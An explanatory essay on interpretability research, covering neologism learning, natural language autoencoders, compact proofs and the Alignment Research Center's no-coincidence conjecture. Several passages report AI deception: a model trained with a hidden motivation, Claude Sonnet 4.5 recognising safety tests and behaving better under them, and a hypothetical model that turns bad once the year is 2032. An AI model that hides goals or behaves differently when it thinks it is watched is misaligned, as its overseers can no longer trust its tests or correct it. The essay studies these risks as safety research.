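That word conveyed a human concept to a machine. To convey a machine's concept to humans, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word to stand for the ones it scored highly. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they requested responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when they requested "extremely not" good ones. In their printed example of the second kind, Gemma refused to give a recipe. The word helped to show that Gemma tends to rate refusals poorly, which is a modest discovery about a familiar concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

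Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further and asked Gemma what its new words meant. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word. Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery, the new words produced on average 92% of the change in behaviour found in the training examples, while descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers produced 83%. Ordinary English could therefore express most of what these words did, although the experimenters had chosen concepts that people already had.

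Some of Gemma's one-word synonyms were baffling. It gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that it had learned to associate with single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Anyone can use it to get shorter answers, but we don't know why it works.

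### Explanations written by models

Another approach is to have a model translate the activations into text. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had given a hidden motivation. Auditors who could read these texts identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

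A model's activations can be explained by a different model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single decoder with 4 billion weights that explains the activations of several models. Models tend to explain their own activations better than other models can, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this to architecture rather than introspection. Another model first has to learn to read activations that the original model already works with.

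Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate rebuilding shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Suppose the first copy wrote "a ship in harbour" whenever the model was about to refuse a request, and the second copy learned to rebuild the right activation from that phrase. The rebuilding could be perfect even though the text was completely misleading. The main training goal doesn't rule this out. The texts are readable because the first copy is initially trained on summaries that Claude wrote, and a penalty then keeps it close to that style.

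*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known, pairs of networks trained together consistently developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. A different training goal, which models the whole range of activations compatible with an explanation, kept the gain in usefulness and limited the increase in unsupported details.

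Interventions provide a better check than rebuilding. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a text that said Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

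A code that only another network can read might still be a compact description of an activation, even counting the length of the network that decodes it. Such a code would be evidence against the claim that networks have no compact description, but it wouldn't give any person an understanding of them. An engineer who asks an AI whether a model will refuse a request, and always gets the right answer, can predict refusals without knowing what causes them. Deutsch would allow the engineer to use tools, and an AI can be a tool for understanding if it teaches the engineer to work out new cases. We can test this by taking the AI away and posing a new case, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters.

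## What an adequate explanation of a network must do

Researchers disagree about what understanding a network requires beyond being able to find out what it will do. Every network meets the easiest standard in use, but nobody has met the hardest for any network larger than a toy model. A Type 2 system could therefore count as explained under one standard and as impossible to explain under another.

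### Knowing the design

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, deny that neural networks are mysterious. In the philosophy of mind, "mysterianism" is the view that people cannot understand the human mind, and Guest and colleagues think it inappropriate at best to extend this view to machines that people have built. Engineers know a network's structure because they designed it, and they know what the network is for and which mathematical function it is trained to approximate. Guest and colleagues complain that people who deny this don't use "understanding" in any technical sense, and that they help to sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

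We can understand a system even if we can't predict its behaviour. Physicists understand the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, but they can't predict its swings for long.

But this knowledge covers only the top and bottom of Marr's three levels and leaves out the algorithm in between. Suppose you have to beat a chess program. You know it is designed to win, and you can inspect every transistor in the computer that runs it. It would help you far more to know that the program looks only three moves ahead, because you could then prepare a threat that takes four. Engineers who train a chess network don't choose how far it looks ahead or how much it relies on memorised positions, so they have to find out afterwards.

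Understanding one neuron isn't enough either. A neuron that compares the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can't compute XOR with any weights, but a few such neurons in two layers can. The function a network is trained to compute is also not fully defined, because engineers specify it through examples, and many functions agree on all the examples but differ elsewhere. The sine-wave network, for instance, departed from the sine wave outside its training range.

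Every trained network, including any Type 2 system, meets the standard that Guest and colleagues propose. People who say nobody understands networks must therefore have a higher standard in mind.

### A short account that runs

One such standard is a compact description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who connected understanding with compression. On their view, we understand observations if we can compress them into an explanation from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file doesn't generally help anyone understand the original. They also want explanations to be "runnable", so that somebody could turn them into a working program. An arrow from Dallas to Texas to Austin isn't runnable until somebody specifies what each step does with its input.

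A Type 2 system can meet this standard if the required accuracy is low. It might meet it even at high accuracy, because a list of several thousand interacting processes can be far shorter than a list of billions of weights. But a person could not grasp any accurate account of the system as a whole.

A small error rate can matter a great deal. If an explanation disagrees with a model on one request in 10,000, and people send the model a billion requests a day, the explanation is wrong on 100,000 of them, and the average error can't be used to identify which ones.

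### Predicting what a change will do

Another standard is that an explanation must predict the effects of interventions, such as the swap of Texas for California. Causal abstraction makes this standard precise. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses refusals as an example. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

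Anyone can predict the effect of a change to a network by making the change in a copy and running the copy. An explanation should therefore pass the test only if it yields the prediction some other way.

A Type 2 system could pass many such tests if researchers changed only one thing at a time. In a network with 1,000 components, there are 1,000 ways to disable one, 499,500 ways to disable two and about 166 million ways to disable three. If the components acted independently, researchers could predict the effect of any combination from the components' separate effects. In a Type 2 system, the components interact too much for that. Some interaction of this kind already complicates tests on real networks. Google DeepMind lists "self-repair", in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled one, among the reasons why interventions don't give clean results.

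Correct predictions can also accompany a wrong explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand at every level. They simulated the chip running three video games and, among other experiments, disabled its transistors one at a time. Without certain transistors, the chip could no longer run Donkey Kong but still ran the other two games. These transistors helped carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the game happened to need, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that the parts specialise in Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

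Anyone could repeat the experiment and see Donkey Kong fail, but testing a fourth game would probably show that the transistor isn't specific to Donkey Kong. The result also bears on Type 2 claims, because the chip has a clean explanation, which its designers wrote down, and standard methods missed it. If similar methods find no clean explanation of a trained network, they may have missed one that exists.

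It therefore makes sense to test methods on cases where somebody already knows the answer. Interpretability researchers can create such cases themselves. In an experiment that Google DeepMind cite, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

### Building the system by hand

A more demanding test comes from Lillicrap and Kording, who imagined a language in which engineers could write a network for recognising images or playing Go directly, without training it. (Copying the weights of a trained network would not count.)

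In principle, even a Type 2 system could pass this test. A complete Type 2 theory lists all the processes and how they interact, and a large team could implement that list, much as teams write operating systems that no member knows in full. The result would also meet Marr's demand for performance. The builders would need every fact about balloons, so a fair version of the test would let them look up such facts in a table and ask them to write only the procedure that uses it.

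Researchers can apply the test to one part of a network at a time. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the sparse transformers, describes such a measure in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Someone writes an explanation of when a feature is active, uses it to simulate the feature's activations, and replaces the real activations in the model with the simulated ones. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for GPT-J's neurons partly passed a similar test. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

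A successful hand-built network would prove that its builders have a theory of the task, but the trained network might do the task differently. For example, someone who builds a network that does modular addition by the clock method has not explained a trained network that uses the pizza method.

### Proving a guarantee

A proof can cover every input, including those that testing can't reach. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a network makes such a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

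The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 51 and 50 and the others are much smaller, 51 gets about 77% of the attention and 50 gets about 23%, so the network outputs 51.

For each network, Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a statement of the form

accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ b.

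The bound is tighter the closer b is to the true accuracy. The length of a proof here means roughly the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to work it out. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and requires no understanding of the network.

A much shorter proof uses only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues showed that if a network of this design is right on every such sequence that can be made from the numbers in a full sequence, it is also right on the full sequence. They had found that order hardly matters, so they could assume the worst order each time instead of checking every one. Even shorter proofs never involve three numbers together and rely more heavily on the explanation.

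| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid considering three numbers together | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The refinement in the third proof relies on some quantities hardly changing when one of the numbers changes, so the proof can use their averages and assume the worst only about the small remaining variation. This understanding doubles the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

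Assuming the worst about everything unexplained weakens what a proof can guarantee. Suppose an explanation ignores 10,000 small effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.01. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified four matrices separately. The error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

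They also found signs that a closer match between explanation and network gives a tighter bound, even when the proofs are equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism.

If a network is a Type 2 system, a short proof must ignore interactions that matter, so its guarantee will be weak. Checking every input is possible in theory but not in practice, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A proof also requires a formal definition of good behaviour, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but very hard to write for giving harmless answers.

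### Reasons that only a machine can read

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants guarantees that are weaker than proofs but apply to whole networks. Its researchers start from a principle of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to find out why.

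The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits without losing any information. Take a circuit whose input and output each have 3n bits. Call it a hit if an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with the right ending, and if the circuit behaves randomly, each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing a hit. The probability of no hits at all is then about

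(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, we would expect about a thousand hits, and the probability of none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has no hits, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

The conjecture says that every circuit without hits has such a reason, and that a computer can check it. More precisely, it says there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a hint. For every circuit without hits, some hint makes the program accept, and the length of that hint is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size. For 99% of random circuits, no hint makes the program accept. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Because the figure is only 99%, a hint can be a good argument that falls short of proof.

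Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that the conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviours leave a detectable structure. They add that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models.

They also want a version for neural networks. This requires random networks whose outputs for different inputs are almost independent, since otherwise a striking pattern in the outputs might not be surprising. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they showed that the outputs are almost independent only if the nonlinear function each neuron applies has an average of zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function that replaces negative values with zero doesn't meet this condition, so the outputs for different inputs grow more alike with every layer.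 Subtracting about 0.4 from the function fixes this by making its average zero.

Even if the conjecture is true, trained networks could still be Type 2 systems, because a hint can be very long. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* accepts that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how often the network will do something catastrophic.

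Knowing a system's structure can make the probability of a rare event easier to estimate. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take around 10¹⁸ random trials to see the catastrophe. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, which takes about three million trials in all.

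The researchers don't want their algorithm to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If it has no explanation of a network and has run it on only 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, getting the output 1 each time, it should count those 100 and infer nothing about the rest. This rule is meant to protect against a network that behaves well only on the inputs somebody happens to check.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) so far has an algorithm that, for plain networks with random weights, estimates the mean output more efficiently on average than random trials do. Trained networks are harder because they contain learned structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the researchers don't fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding such structure and turning it into a hint. It speculates that the hint for AlphaZero might be a series of programs, starting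 with the short training code and continuing with longer ones that run faster.

A hint may also exist that no one can find. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so well that no feasible inspection of its code reveals more than its output for each input. The researchers therefore plan to watch training and record structure as it forms, before it can become unreadable.

### Who needs the explanation, and how precise it must be

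A long explanation that only an algorithm can read would be useless to most people who deal with a network. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that the right explanation depends on who wants it. He builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know everything relevant about it, which makes opacity relative to the person rather than a property of the network alone.

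Zednik's example is a program that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller has to know what to type in and which output to pass on. An engineer who wants to improve the program has to know which internal variables to change. A regulator may want to know whether the program breaks anti-discrimination law. Zednik matches such people with the questions at Marr's levels of analysis: what a system does, why, how and where.

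A Type 2 system could thus be transparent to the teller but opaque to the engineer. Humphreys also described a stronger kind of opacity, in which a person couldn't acquire the relevant knowledge with the time, money and computing power available. Zednik notes that better methods can make this kind of opacity rarer. Whether a network is incomprehensible in this sense therefore depends partly on the tools available.

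The purpose of an explanation also determines how precise it has to be. The carrying rule is good enough for someone who only wants a rough idea of how Qwen3-4B adds, but not for someone who wants to predict its errors. A network whose task is heavy-tailed may even look like a Type 1 system at low precision and a Type 2 system at high precision. Asking whether anyone can explain a network is therefore not very meaningful unless we also say how much error is acceptable.

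This view is easy to abuse, because people can choose a purpose that suits the explanation they already have. They have less freedom when the purpose is safety, since one rare failure may be what the explanation was supposed to rule out.

### Two research programmes

At the end of 2025, researchers at two leading companies publicly disagreed about how fully they should try to explain networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer sought to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), favours research that people can check on today's models through concrete tasks related to safety.

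The team's main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour in safety tests had dropped to 0%. The model often recognised the tests and behaved especially well in them. Researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

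Google DeepMind also regret how they measured progress on sparse autoencoders, which they spent much of 2024 on. They knew how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations but not how accurate they needed to be for any purpose. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected detectors built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, and the tests showed that this was mostly wrong.

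In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends the older ambition, while granting that full understanding may be impossible. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and ambitious ones to using a proper debugger, which reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also thinks that an engineer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future models will probably differ a lot from present ones. As a sign of progress, he points out that a well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, whereas his team explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, his team's circuits come from models specially trained to be easy to interpret.

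One commenter replied that no human can hold all the detail that an AI takes in from the world. Looking up details as needed doesn't solve this, because a fully reliable answer to one question also requires an argument that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network would change it. If Gao's programme relies on strong but imperfect arguments instead, the commenter sees little difference between it and the pragmatic approach.

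The commenter's objection is essentially that networks are Type 2 systems. If so, Gao's aim cannot be fully achieved, although his methods could still explain many parts of a network. The pragmatic programme would lose little. DeepMind's disappointment is weak evidence for the objection, both for the reason Marr gave about failed searches and because a few years is a short time to look. Both sides agree that some researchers should continue the search, which seems sensible, but no safety plan should depend on its success.

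### Safety claims about a Type 2 system

Each standard supports a different kind of claim about safety.

| Standard | Can a Type 2 system meet it? | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Known design and purpose | Always | Limits that follow from the design, such as how many layers of calculation precede each word |
| Short account at a stated accuracy | Only with large errors or a long list | Claims about what the model usually does |
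| Predicted interventions | For a few changes at a time | Confidence in a particular repair, under conditions like those tested |
| Building by hand | In principle, from a very long list | Knowledge of every part, but not of everything the parts do together |
| Formal guarantee | Only a weak one, or by checking every input | A limit on how often the model fails at a precisely defined task |
| Estimate from a machine-readable explanation | Possibly | A probability for disasters too rare to observe |

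If networks are Type 2 systems and nobody learns to make estimates of the last kind, developers will have to rely mainly on testing behaviour. Tests can support strong claims about common situations. If a model passes a million randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million requests of the same kind. A model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail on almost 3,000 of them.

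Most of the risk comes from the condition "of the same kind". Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out that a failure too rare to appear in random tests can become much more common when circumstances change. He imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary tests before then would reveal the problem. Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour under test raises another difficulty, because if a model can recognise tests, they are unrepresentative however many are run.

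Partial explanations can help here even if a complete one is impossible. Subtracting a single direction made tests of Sonnet 4.5 more informative, although the model may have had other ways to recognise a test. Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers need a portfolio of methods, each of which adds some confidence that a system is safe. Combining methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. If a model can recognise all ten kinds of test, for example, using ten adds little to using one.

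A mathematician responding to Gao's post suggested that small regions of the data might each have a mechanistic explanation even if the network as a whole has none. Developers could then restrict a model to the regions they had explained. They would need a reliable way to tell when a request falls outside those regions, and there would have to be few enough regions to explain.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking the answer instead of the network. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language and a small program verifies every step, the proof is sound even if the model is a Type 2 system, but no such program exists for medical advice.
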